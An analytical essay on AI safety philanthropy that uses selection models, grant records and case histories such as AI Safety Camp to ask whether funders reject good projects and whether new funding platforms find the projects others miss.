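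He imagined two groups of 100 projects. In the first, one project does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each, and the other 95 do roughly nothing. Funding all of them does 600 units of good overall (1,000 − 400). In the second, two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, so funding all of them does 1,000 units of harm overall.

Suppose a strict funder backs only ten projects. It has a 50% chance of picking each success and a 2% chance of picking each harmful project. A lenient funder rejects only the projects that look dangerous, which removes half the harmful projects but also a tenth of the successes. The table gives the average results.

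| Approach | One success, four mild harms | Two successes, three severe harms |
|---|---|---|
| Fund all 100 | +600 | −1,000 |
| Fund the ten that look best | +492 | +940 |
| Reject only what looks dangerous | +700 | +300 |

Funding everything does better than strict selection when harms are mild and the one great success is hard to recognise. Even a strict funder that never made a harmful grant would need to find the success more than 60% of the time to beat +600 in that group. Strict selection is far better when harms are as large as successes. But lenient screening does better than funding everything in both groups, so Chen's argument supports looser screening more than no screening.

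The comparison so far also ignores that funding all 100 projects costs ten times as much as funding ten. If the money for each project could do 2 units of good elsewhere, strict selection would do more good in the first group, by 472 units to 400. Funding nearly everything therefore makes sense only for a funder with a lot of money and few better uses for it.

Chen suspected that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm, and that the best ones often don't look impressive at the start. But Zhang's experience led him to think that the Survival and Flourishing Fund and FTX's Future Fund had made more very bad grants than the Long-Term Future Fund, and he saw little sign of more great successes to make up for them.

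This is weak evidence, as Zhang more or less admitted when he called his comparison a "lower-rigor" guess. He was judging competitors by his own standards while his fund was asking for donations. The Future Fund had also begun only the year before, so even an outstanding project had had little time to show results. Even Zhang's colleagues often disagreed about projects that could do either great good or great harm.

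### Who decides what counts as harmful?

Two people in the 2023 exchange thought warnings like Zabel's had kept power with a few people. Larissa said she had heard such warnings most often from people who went on to do the most harm to the effective altruism movement. Kerry said people had used the argument to centralise funding around Open Philanthropy, which had itself supported OpenAI. Kerry wanted funders to tell donors about the risks and then trust them to decide.

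These complaints bear on the remedy for the unilateralist's curse, not on the curse itself, which follows from probability no matter who points it out. Bostrom and colleagues recommend deferring to the group, but a group is more reliable than its members only if they make different mistakes. A single dominant funder that asks others to trust its judgement can't offer that advantage. If it also has a poor record of spotting harm, others have even less reason to defer to it.

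*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that people who act against the majority, such as Harriet Tubman and the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis, have mostly helped the world. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may favour such people, although we may remember the successes better. They suggest that the curse could have helped in the past by offsetting a strong pressure to conform, and that this pressure may now be weaker, at least in science. Commenters on the essay added that modern technology makes mistakes harder to reverse, and that the curse assumes everyone wants the same outcome. Two funders with different values may disagree about a grant without either being wrong.

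The essay's advice is that anyone who opposes an action should name a specific harm, not just appeal to the curse. This seems right, but funders who keep their reasons private can't fully follow it. A funder could at least tell another donor in confidence whether it refused because it suspected a danger or because it had no time, which would be quite informative.

The number of donors may soon grow as Anthropic's staff begin to give, which Transformer covers in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* According to *incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, most of these employees would rather find a fund manager they trust than evaluate charities themselves, and delegating in this way would protect them from dishonest pitches. It would also leave fewer people able to fund a harmful project alone. But a reader objected that the existing funds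 have many views in common, and that relying on them would concentrate power in a few dozen people.

### Evidence on the share of harmful projects

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many rejected AI safety projects would do harm. Zabel gave no figure, Parikh didn't separate harmful projects from those that had little potential, and the commenter who mentioned a quarter was only giving an example. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* implies that the fund rejected 615 applications in the year to March 2023. About 150 of those projects would be harmful if the share were a quarter, and about 30 if it were one in 20.

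Other evidence suggests that weak projects are more common than harmful ones. The manager who published the disguised cases said the fund mostly rejected projects because the likely results didn't justify the cost. He had chosen the cases partly to illustrate possible harm, yet about half involved work that was merely unoriginal, careless or unproductive. Someone who handled applications for a network of effective altruist donors also thought most bad proposals would achieve almost nothing but weren't especially risky. That network covered many causes, though, and harmful projects may be more common in AI safety.

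Funders could also overestimate how many proposals are harmful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposals are harmful, and a funder recognises 80 of them but also wrongly suspects 90 of the 900 harmless ones. It would then think 17% of proposals are harmful when the true share is 10%, and more than half of its suspicions would be wrong.

Records of past grants don't settle the question. Sempere sorted the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants by how successful they were, but had no category for grants that did harm. One of the fund's managers later said the fund hadn't tracked harmful grants well enough to name its ten worst, but was working on this. The fund's old scores might help, since they ran from −5 to +5. If managers gave negative scores to projects they expected to do harm, counting those scores would show how many projects they thought harmful, at least among those they scored carefully.

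## What became of projects that large funders turned down?

Some projects go ahead after a large funder declines them, and their results are the most direct evidence on whether the funder was wrong. The best-documented case is AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme where teams of newcomers work on a research or policy project for about three months. It began in 2018 and has often had very little money.

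### AI Safety Camp nearly closes

In January 2024 AI Safety Camp announced, in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, that it was running its ninth edition without funds. The edition had 130 participants and 26 projects, on subjects from the inner workings of AI models to copyright lawsuits. The organisers had run out of savings and would not run a tenth edition unpaid. One private donor had given €5,000, five others had offered $7,000 on Manifund, and a minimal camp would need only another $21,000.

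The Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy had both evaluated the camp and declined to fund it. Oliver Habryka assessed it for the Long-Term Future Fund, probably for the 2023 edition. He still approved of the fund's grants to earlier camps, but he thought the people leading the projects had become much weaker. He considered funding only the few teams he liked, but recommended against any grant. One organiser believed that the public image of her colleague Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns to stop AI development, was putting donors off. The head of Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team said the organisers' involvement in protests had not affected its decision.

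Thomas Kwa, a commenter on the announcement, put the chance that funders had a good reason to decline at more than 30%. He argued that MATS now attracted stronger applicants, and he doubted Ellen's ability to tell good research from bad. He found only two papers from 2022 or later among those the camp listed, neither at a top conference.

Linda Linsefors, who ran the camp with Ellen, replied that MATS makes the camp unnecessary only if top talent is all that matters and MATS never rejects anyone worth accepting. The second condition is doubtful, because MATS applications only weakly predicted mentors' later ratings. Linsefors had also seen camp participants go on to join MATS. She said that most of the camp's value came from what people learned, so a list of its papers leaves out whatever its alumni published afterwards.

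The donor who gave the €5,000 worked at Apollo Research and might never have become a safety researcher without the camp. They thought that four of the six people on their team had attended one. But the donor had attended an earlier camp, and Habryka's doubts were about the later ones.

### Was the refusal a mistake?

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024) has the same gap. The camp commissioned it, and two of Arb's directors were alumni, although a colleague did the investigation. Arb checked the publication records of 101 people from the fourth to sixth camps. It found that 21 had first published on AI after attending, and judged that 8 of them had plausibly changed careers because of the camp. From this it estimated that 5–10% of participants become safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher.

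Arb's survey allows a more pessimistic estimate. Only 24 of 249 people replied, and 4 of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. If it wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the rate is 1.6%.

The tenth camp cost $189,000, according to Ellen's final report on Manifund. If it had as many participants as the ninth, each new researcher cost about $15,000 to $29,000 on Arb's main estimate, or about $90,000 on its pessimistic one. For comparison, Arb calculated that the Long-Term Future Fund paid about $80,000 to support an existing researcher for a year. So the camp could be good value even if its effect is small, provided later editions work as well as the ones Arb studied.

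The grants that camp projects later received come closer to testing Habryka's judgement. AI Safety Camp's fundraising case for its eleventh edition lists about $1.4 million in such grants. One team from the eighth edition, probably the edition Habryka assessed, received $594,000 of that for work on policy proposals for high-risk AI. Open Philanthropy gave it $200,000 and SFF gave $184,000.

The Long-Term Future Fund therefore seems to have turned down a camp that produced at least one team other large funders wanted to support. This is consistent with Habryka's view, since he had liked a few of the teams and may have liked this one. But it shows a drawback of judging a programme by its average project, if its best team accounts for much of its value. Together, Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund supplied about four-fifths of the $1.4 million, so they funded many of the camp's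 results even when they were unwilling to fund the camp itself.

Donors on Manifund eventually gave about $68,000 towards the tenth edition of AI Safety Camp, including two gifts of $15,000, and by the end of April 2024 the organisers had announced that it would go ahead. An eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* records that SFF recommended $90,000 for the camp in its 2025 round, plus up to $110,000 to match other donations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated applications for SFF, wrote that he would start with this camp if he were going to back a programme for newcomers, though he was relying partly on its reputation.

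On this evidence, the camp was probably worth its modest cost. But the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money in 2023, and nobody has shown that the camp was better than the other projects the fund could have supported.

### Other projects that funders declined

| Project | Who declined | Stated reason | Who paid instead | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | Long-Term Future Fund, about 2023; Open Philanthropy | The fund thought project leads had become weaker | Private donors, then SFF | Two more camps by April 2026 |
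| Manifold | Y Combinator and a programme in the Bahamas, about 2021 | – | Astral Codex Ten | A popular forecasting site |
| Manifund | SFF gave $90,000 of up to $1.2 million requested, 2024 | – | Other donors | $6 million in grants made in 2025 |
| Lawsuits against AI companies (Ellen) | A prospective donor, 2023 | Doubts about Ellen's approach | Nobody on Manifund | The camp later hosted a copyright project |
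| Center for AI Policy | Five funders, by 2025 | Doubts about its political skill; better uses for the money | Nobody on the scale it needed | Closed by June 2025 |

Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, is an example from outside AI safety. Austin Chen, one of its founders, admits that it looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for a small grant from Astral Codex Ten. He is not a neutral judge of how well it turned out. Y Combinator looks for companies that will make enormous profits, so it could have been right to turn Manifold down even if Manifold has been useful.

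Partial funding, the complaint Woods heard most often, is hard to interpret. Manifund, which grew out of Manifold, waited about five months and received less than a tenth of the maximum it had requested from SFF, but still grew quickly. It might have grown faster with the full amount, or SFF's other grantees might have made better use of the money. Funders can also keep a grant small on purpose. Someone involved with a different funding panel said it had more money available but gave one applicant a low sum to discourage the idea and support a change of career.

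Declined projects that came to nothing are easier to find than ones that had a fair chance and failed. The Center for AI Policy closed because it ran out of money, so its closure doesn't show that the funders were right about its political skill. When Ellen planned to organise lawsuits against AI companies, a prospective donor questioned whether his mindset and negotiating skills were constructive, and would rather have paid him to lead a protest march. Ellen's Manifund record shows no donations to the plan, so nobody can say how the lawsuits would have gone.

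A better test would be a project that did badly after one funder declined it and another backed it. Zhang hasn't named the grants by other funders that he thinks were very bad, and the founders of projects that did badly have little reason to come forward.

### People who never applied

A funder can also miss a good project because nobody submits it. Akash, who published the 2023 Facebook exchange in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, thought this had been common. FTX's Future Fund had given individuals money to regrant, and people said that these regrantors had made little difference because many of their grants looked like ones the Long-Term Future Fund would have made anyway. Akash disagreed, arguing that many of the recipients would never have thought of applying to a fund and that the regrantors had felt responsible for finding them.

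The explanation is plausible, though Akash gave no names or numbers, and someone who received money without asking may not know whether they would eventually have applied. One reader gave the example of a newcomer who wants to spend time among AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area. After looking up rents there, they might think the request too ridiculous to make. A fund that published what it considered a reasonable amount would hear from more such people.

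In 2024, Open Philanthropy almost missed a small project that fit one of its open calls. Gavin Leech of Arb Research was raising money for an overview of the year's AI safety work. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker happened to read about it in a forum post by Chen, and Open Philanthropy decided to recommend $5,000 on top of the about $10,000 that others had given. The grantmaker pointed out that the overview had been eligible for the open call all along.

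Chen had known about the call but hadn't thought the project would fit. The examples seemed to be about reaching the general public, and he thought Open Philanthropy mostly wanted projects above $100,000. He guessed the form could take from three hours to two days, and he had read "3 months or less" as a wait of about three months for a decision. The grantmaker replied that the team made many grants below $100,000 and would probably have decided much sooner. Chen runs a grant platform, so a student or software engineer would be even more likely to misread a call like this.

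Funders may also avoid certain projects before judging their merit. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, and in *Closing the LTFF* (2026) a manager of the fund described gradually limiting which grants to consider. The fund belonged to a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy could create legal or reputational risks for the charity. Many of the grants that had most excited the manager were of these kinds. The manager thought the charity's caution was reasonable, but some good projects presumably lost their chance of a grant because of it.

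### Grants just below the bar

The Long-Term Future Fund's disguised examples are the closest thing to a public list of good projects that a funder knowingly turned down. Parikh and Zhang published ten in November 2023, including a $50,000 plan to study the knowledge stored in language models and build lie detectors for them. Another applicant wanted $130,000 for a year of research on the mathematics of how AI models learn. A software engineer asked for $50,000 to move into AI safety, partly by experimenting on a program that plays the board game Go.

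A second list, *The grant decision boundary*, followed in late 2024. It describes nine projects, with budgets totalling $566,000, that the fund either narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected. One reader complained that it doesn't show which ones were accepted. Three people asked for $65,000 to measure whether language models pursue goals, and another asked for $60,000 to study whether models might behave deceptively once they recognise their situation.

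Several of these projects still look worthwhile, judging only by their subjects. Detecting lies and hidden goals matters more now that AI agents have hacked Hugging Face. Experiments on a Go program look less useful, though that grant was mainly meant to help someone change careers. Together, the ten projects on the 2023 list would have cost slightly more than a thousandth of what Coefficient committed in August 2026.

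But a project on a good subject can still be weak. The applicant who wanted to build lie detectors had already completed a smaller grant, which the managers called fairly successful but not among the best 5% of the previous year. The fund based each 2023 example on one to three real applications and changed the details, so only its managers could look up what became of them.

### Why these histories can mislead

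People forget rejected projects unless they become famous. Suppose a funder rejects 600 projects, 60 of them find money elsewhere, and 6 of those succeed. Critics can name six mistakes, and defenders can reply that only 10% of the projects that went ahead succeeded. Neither figure gives the success rate that all 600 would have had with funding. That rate could be anywhere from 1%, if none of the other 540 would have succeeded, to 91%, if all of them would have. The 60 probably had better prospects than the rest, because another funder had chosen them.

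A rejection can also make a project worse, which then makes the rejection look justified. Ellen thinks the third and fourth camps were the weakest. Both ran on very little money, but he was also burned out during the third, and the pandemic forced the fourth online at short notice. Linsefors stopped organising before the eleventh. Chen wondered whether the camp's organisers were leaving because funders wouldn't pay, and funders were holding back because organisers had left.

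Applicants may also give up. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* warns that repeated rejections can drive people out of the field, and that many programmes send the same letter to those who narrowly missed a place as to everyone else. But some applicants improve their plans after a refusal, as research on early rejection in other sciences suggests. The camp now lets donors earmark gifts of $5,000 or more for particular kinds of project, which it had long resisted because it feared conflict among the organisers. If a project succeeds after changing its plan, the original refusal may have been correct.

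A later funder can also change a project. Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog, gave Manifold both money and exposure to its readers. The exposure was especially valuable because the site needed people to place bets. Y Combinator turned Manifold down before the site had that exposure.

### A study that would answer the question

A funder could avoid most of these problems by following up with everyone it considered, including the applicants it rejected. It would need a score for each application, recorded before anyone knew how the project turned out. The Long-Term Future Fund has many such scores, and it also raised its bar for funding. According to *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?*, an application with an average score of 2.7 would have won a grant in early 2023 but not after July. Comparing the outcomes of applicants who scored between 2.5 and 2.9 before and after the change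 would show how much difference a grant made to people whom the fund's managers had rated about equally.

However, managers generally scored applications by how likely they were to reach the bar, not by how much good they would do for the money. After the bar rose, a manager may have needed to be more impressed to give the same 2.7, so the later group could be stronger than the earlier one. New evaluators could check this by scoring a mix of old applications from both periods without seeing the dates.

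Comparing projects near the funding bar would also miss any excellent projects that got low scores. Suppose three of the 615 applications that the fund rejected in the year to March 2023 would have been outstanding. A random sample of 100 rejections would include none of the three 59% of the time, so it would be better to follow up all 615. At an hour each, one person would need about 15 weeks for a first search, recording whether each project found other money, went ahead without any, changed or stopped. The study could estimate what the stopped projects would have achieved only by comparing them with similar projects that went ahead.

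People who don't know which projects the funder chose should then rate the results. At least two should rate each project, so that the study can measure their agreement. They should also score benefits and harms separately. The camp's organisers, for example, list alumni who took jobs at OpenAI but consider those jobs net negative, while another rater might count them as successes. Astral Codex Ten, which publishes follow-ups on its own grants, couldn't decide whether one grant had succeeded. It had supported a campaign to change how Seattle votes. The campaign's proposal failed, but voters passed a rival proposal that opponents had put forward to draw support away from it.

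Training programmes could do a similar study more easily, because all 17 that Thomas-Walters examined in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* score their applicants and keep their contact details. The choice of cut-off matters, though. *Where do MATS alumni go?* explains that in 2026 MATS used a numerical score to choose about 600 applicants for the final stage. Comparing people just above and just below that cut-off would show little, because only about one in five of the 600 received an offer. If one in ten of those just above it got in, and MATS raised their chance of an AI safety job by 20 percentage points, the share with such jobs would differ by only 2 points between the two groups, so MATS would learn more from its waiting list.

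Rejected applicants might object to strangers rating their careers, so funders should ask for permission on the application form. The Long-Term Future Fund asked applicants for permission before passing their live applications to Lightcone Commons in 2026. If Lightcone keeps its evaluators' rankings and, two or three years later, asks every applicant, funded or not, what they are doing, it will have most of the data for this study.

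## Do additional funders find good projects that the large ones miss?

Woods told rejected applicants to try other funders. By late 2026 they had more options, including several funds and platforms that did not exist in 2023. A new funder can support a project that the large ones could not afford or whose merit they failed to see. These two benefits can be separated in the selection model, where most of the gain comes from the extra money.

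### What a second funder adds

In the model, a funder with 1,000 proposals and money for 100 grants misses 53 of the best 100 projects if its estimates have a correlation of 0.71 with true value. Now add a second funder with the same budget and the same accuracy, whose errors are unrelated to the first funder's. A project just good enough for the best tenth has a 70% chance of rejection by each funder, so both reject it 49% of the time. For a project at the start of the best hundredth, the chance of two rejections is only 9%. Averaged over the whole best tenth:

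share both miss = average of (chance that one misses)² ≈ 30%

This is slightly more than 28% (0.53 × 0.53) because projects that are hard for one funder to recognise are also hard for the other.

The two funders choose 32 of the same projects, so together they back 168. Of the 68 that the second funder adds, 23 belong in the top 100, and most of the other 45 are still decent. The 68 added projects average 0.99 standard deviations above the typical proposal, compared with 1.24 for the first funder's grants.

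| Arrangement | Projects funded | From the true top 100 | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder | 100 | 47 | 53 |
| One funder with more money | 168 | 64 | 104 |
| Two funders, unrelated errors | 168 | 70 | 98 |
| Two funders, half their errors shared | 149 | 63 | 86 |
| Two estimates averaged, no extra money | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| Two estimates averaged, more money | 168 | 76 | 92 |

If the first funder had made 168 grants from its own list, it would have found 64 of the best 100 projects. So of the 23 projects gained in going from 47 to 70, 17 come from the extra spending and 6 from better judgement. The second opinion helps more if the funders average their estimates before choosing, which finds 58 of the best 100 instead of 47 for the same money.

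A new funder also gets more from reading proposals that nobody has examined than from reconsidering ones that a careful funder has rejected. When it is the first to read the proposals, 47% of its grants go to projects in the top 100. Of the 68 projects that only the second funder backs, 34% are in the top 100.

### How independent are the funders?

Funders who hold the same beliefs make some of the same mistakes. Suppose half of the variance in each funder's errors comes from a shared source, such as distrust of public campaigns. Two funders would then choose 51 of the same projects instead of 32, and together they would miss 37% of the best tenth of projects. One funder making the same number of grants would miss 40%, so the second funder's judgment adds very little.

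AI safety funders share many people and donors. According to Manifund, Lowe Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund and also evaluates for Lightcone Commons, and JueYan Zhang, who founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, advises Schmidt Sciences on its safety programme. Tallinn and Moskovitz fund both the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and much of Lightcone Commons, and Mowshowitz has evaluated for both. BlueDot received $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025. The 13 funders in the table therefore can't be counted as 13 separate opinions, although the overlap doesn't prove that these people think alike, and a donor can fund judgements very different from its own.

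In 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and another programme, Lightspeed Grants, ran funding rounds at the same time, which created a natural test. SFF says the two had similar applicants and funders but different groups of evaluators. If neither group was influenced by the other's decisions, comparing the applicants they backed would show how far their judgments agreed. A large overlap would not show that both groups missed the same good projects, because two accurate groups would also choose many of the same projects.

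Scott Alexander is trying to separate differences in outlook from noise in how people value AI safety work. In October 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 456*, he asked people who know the field to put values on about 80 AI safety accomplishments. In a second survey, he asks them to predict the values he would choose. If their predictions are as scattered as their own answers, much of the apparent disagreement comes from the difficulty of choosing numbers, and a second evaluator can help average out that noise.

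### How the S-process combines opinions

SFF's S-process, short for "simulation process", deals with disagreement by letting each evaluator direct some of the money. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* explains that evaluators state how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and revise those figures as they talk with one another. Donors then state how much they value each additional dollar that a given evaluator directs. Software uses both sets of figures to simulate where the money would go.

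Suppose a donor has $400,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ana and Ben, equally, so the donor lets each of them direct $200,000. Three groups have applied. The table shows the units of good each evaluator expects from a group's first and second $100,000.

| | Research lab | Training course | Public campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, then 8 | 9, then 7 | 0, then 0 |
| Ben | 5, then 3 | 4, then 3 | 8, then 6 |
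| Average | 7.5, then 5.5 | 6.5, then 5 | 4, then 3 |

The evaluators take turns giving $100,000 to whatever they value most at that point:

1. Ana funds the lab, which she values at 10.
2. Ben funds the campaign, which he values at 8.
3. Ana funds the course. Its first $100,000 is worth 9 to her, and the lab's second is worth 8.
4. Ben funds the campaign again. The lab and the course already have their first $100,000, and he values a second at only 3 for either of them, against 6 for the campaign.

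The campaign ends up with $200,000, and the lab and the course get $100,000 each. A committee that averaged the scores would have split all the money between the lab and the course and given the campaign nothing. If the donor trusted Ana more and let her direct $300,000, she would also fund the lab's second $100,000, leaving Ben only $100,000 for the campaign. Donors can still adjust the final amounts.

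This is deliberate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* says the process favours "things that at least one recommender is excited to fund" over things that all of them like. This helps projects whose value only one recommender can see, but also projects that only one recommender has overrated, and we can't tell from the figures in the table which kind the campaign is. In the selection model, averaging the recommenders' judgements finds more of the strongest projects when everyone's errors are random. Following the enthusiast works better if the best projects look odd to most people, or if the enthusiast knows something the others don't.

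Evaluators could also game the process by leaving a popular project for the others to fund and saving their own share for a favourite. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the other evaluators would easily notice anyone who tried this.

### Speculation Grants and the 2026 round

A project normally has to get past a separate group of judges, called Speculators, before those evaluators consider it. SFF gives each of about 40 Speculators a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, from which they can approve Speculation Grants without waiting for a round. Their combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. An earlier SFF notice, *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, described about 20 grantors with $10 million between them.

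A Speculation Grant also guarantees the project a place in the next S-process round, and over 95% of the applications that SFF has evaluated in past rounds had received one. An applicant therefore needs to convince only one of the 40 Speculators, which is much easier than convincing a committee. But applications that no Speculator backs will probably never reach the main evaluators. Someone who works on the rounds pointed out that evaluators can now add such an application if they assess it themselves.

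The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected its main 2026 round to recommend $14–28 million, but the round recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants. All three of the round's tracks considered the same eligible applications, as SFF had promised in its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

| Source of the recommendation | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10–20M | $13.49M |
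| Freedom Track | $2–4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness Track | $2–4M | $8.02M |
| "Synthetic Mean Recommender" | – | $10.40M |

The last row is presumably an average of the evaluators' figures, so SFF seems to have used some averaging alongside the usual process. The Freedom Track received almost eight times the top of its estimated range, which suggests that the donors relied on its evaluators far more than SFF had planned.

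The total alone is poor evidence that SFF found projects others had missed. Moskovitz joined as a second donor and supplied almost half the money. SFF recommended 84% more money than in 2025 but made only 31% more grants. The average grant rose from about $390,000 to about $549,000, so larger grants accounted for more of the growth than additional ones did. SFF had also exceeded an estimate in 2025, before Moskovitz joined. It reported that its Main Track evaluators recommended $14.97 million that year, against an expected $6–12 million.

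Mowshowitz thought the 2026 applicants were much better than before and would have been happy to see far more money go to his choices. He also thought the process was breaking down. More than 200 applications remained after the first filter, and evaluators are supposed to spend about 30 hours on a round, which leaves about nine minutes per application if they spend no time in meetings. Several hurried evaluators may catch what one overlooks, but each will be less accurate than someone who can study a proposal for a month.

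### Reaching people who would not apply

The S-process can only help projects that somebody has noticed. Manifund's regrantors can go looking for them, and anyone can post a public proposal on its site. Manifund had directed about $7.05 million to roughly 167 projects in 2026 by 1 November, an average of about $42,000 each. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund alone accounted for $2.77 million in grants there, so the platform depends less on independent donors than its design suggests. One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, also leads the Falcon Fund, a $500,000 pool on the site that aims to make decisions within a week.

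BlueDot mainly addresses the effort required to assess small requests. Its 1,181 rapid grants average just under $3,000 and take about 15 minutes to apply for. Its 95 career transition grants average about $59,000. Coefficient handed its career funding programme over to BlueDot in September 2026, so some of BlueDot's applicants would previously have gone to Coefficient. BlueDot also makes seed grants of up to $200,000 and introduces recipients to larger funders, which could help newcomers who would never have reached Coefficient or Longview directly.

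Short application forms save everyone time, but *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, a report on an earlier scheme for small grants, found that they disadvantaged plans that were hard to describe briefly. The scheme asked for more information when the form alone wasn't enough to judge an application.

Through Project Tailwind, Coefficient seeks to fund organisations that nobody has proposed yet. It publishes a list of initiatives it wants and offers between $200,000 and more than $200 million, depending on how developed the organisation is. This could fill gaps that Coefficient already recognises. It helps a founder much less if Coefficient undervalues their idea, because Coefficient both writes the list and chooses among the applicants. The call opened only in September 2026, so any organisations it produces have had little time to show results.

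### Public reviews on grantmaking.ai

In July 2026 a new platform, grantmaking.ai, gave away $1 million from the donor Anton Makiievskyi. Applicants could ask for $5,000 to $50,000, and most of each application was public. The reviewers were Gavin Leech of Arb Research, Ryan Kidd of MATS, and Abramovitch. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, the organisers also set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to award to projects, so people outside the usual funders could earn a grant budget by showing good judgement in public.

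The round drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, the organisers screened out 143, and 33 received money, an average of $30,303 each. If all 33 were among those endorsed, 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Funding them at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million. Yet someone answering questions for the platform had told a prospective applicant that there seemed to be too much funding and too few great applicants. That could still be true if an endorsement meant only that a project looked worthwhile. If it meant more than that, the round was short of money while Coefficient was preparing to spend a billion dollars.

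Public reviews help donors avoid repeating each other's work and let applicants see and answer criticism. But reviewers who read each other's opinions before forming their own may lose the independence that makes a second opinion useful. One commenter suggested collecting reviewers' initial views privately and then recording how discussion changed them. The organisers had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for the first round.

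Manifund, which distributed the money, says grantees must post public progress updates every quarter. These should give a better picture of the 33 winners than most funders publish, but they won't cover the other 548 applications. In a retrospective published on 14 August, the organisers said they had many ideas for the future but needed time to settle their plans. They had not announced a second round by November.

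### Sharing the bill

A project can also go unfunded even when several donors like it, because each hopes another will pay, leaving them more money for projects that only they value. Lightcone Commons contrasts this with investing, where the first investor in a good company gets the largest stake for their money.

Lightcone Commons adapts the S-process for any large donor. It makes donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one donor is distributing $1 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another is distributing $3 million and would give it up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, so the first donor pays $25,000 and the second pays $75,000. The second then pays the remaining $50,000 alone. Donors can see the split before they commit, and nobody can block another donor's grant.

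Habryka's launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, describes changes meant to reduce the strain on SFF's evaluators. They may ignore subjects they don't understand, they need not attend meetings, and no application needs a Speculation Grant first. Donors can also give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If one of them gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards that project $50,000, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into that person's budget. The budget therefore runs out unless other evaluators later support the person's choices. This rewards spotting good projects before others do, but it does little to help someone who is right about projects that others continue to undervalue.

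Payment creates a similar pressure. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that donors send through them, in addition to the 3% that Lightcone charges. If 15 evaluators shared $45 million equally, each would earn $60,000 at the full rate, which is good pay for a job that needs 20 to 30 hours a round once an evaluator has settled in. The fee depends on persuading donors, and nobody will know for years which evaluators were right. Staff also rate each application from one to five stars before the evaluators see it. One commenter asked whether this would steer the money towards the staff's preferences. The ratings could at least lead 15 evaluators to overlook the same application because it looked unpromising.

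Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, but by November the estimate was about $45 million. The evaluators' choices were due in late October, and the site has since announced that the grants have been decided. One recipient, the forecasting site Manifold, said it would get $275,000. The size of the round shows that donors were willing to use the platform. To learn whether it found neglected projects, we would need to know how many recipients had already been turned down elsewhere, how many had never applied to a large funder, and how many were about to get the money anyway.

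### Paying for results

Lightcone also runs the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. In its first round, run by email, the fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. It has separately paid $75,000 in prizes for completed work, and it hoped to award over $60,000 more in December 2026.

Prizes remove one large source of error, because judges can read the research instead of guessing how it will go. The judges still have to decide whether it matters, which is often harder. Because prizes are paid only after the work is done, a researcher with savings or a university post can take the risk, but a software engineer who needs $20,000 to change careers probably can't. An investor or a regrantor could pay the engineer in advance in return for a share of any later prize, if prizes were large and regular enough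 to make that worthwhile.

### What a low acceptance rate means

Several of these rounds funded fewer than one in ten applicants, but a low acceptance rate does not by itself show that funders rejected many good projects.

| Round | Applications | Funded | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Fund's open call | 159 | 7 | 4% |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 6% |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6% |
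| Corrigibility Research Fund, first round | More than 100 | 8 | Under 8% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | – | 327 | 37% |
| SFF, main 2026 round | More than 200 after a first filter | 115 | Under 58% |

The acceptance rates count different sets of applications. SFF's rate would be lower if it included everyone who failed to get a Speculation Grant. Bergal and five colleagues reported that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted 50% of the applications it considered properly, but 37% when they included those it had rejected at a glance.

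An easy application form can also lower a fund's acceptance rate. Suppose a fund with money for 30 projects receives 300 applications, 60 of which are good. It accepts 10% and turns down at least 30 good ones. The next year it shortens the form, and 300 more people apply with hopeless ideas. The acceptance rate falls to 5%, although the number of good projects it must decline hasn't changed. Lightcone Commons asks only four main questions, and grantmaking.ai lets one person submit several applications, so both should expect low rates. AI-written text has also made it much easier to apply everywhere, and Lightcone checks applications for signs of it.

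A funder's reasons for its refusals are more informative. The European AI Fund's *What we learnt from the Ecosystem Grants Programme open call* says that the fund, which helps European civil society groups respond to AI, could have supported at least three times as many applicants with a larger budget. It had only €200,000 to give, so we can't infer much about its staff's judgement from its rejections. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025*, Alexander told the 612 unsuccessful applicants that many of them had great ideas. He couldn't investigate some of these ideas deeply enough, had conflicts of interest over others, and didn't have enough money for the rest. Those grants covered many causes besides AI safety, but they show that a funder can turn down good projects in a single round for several unrelated reasons.

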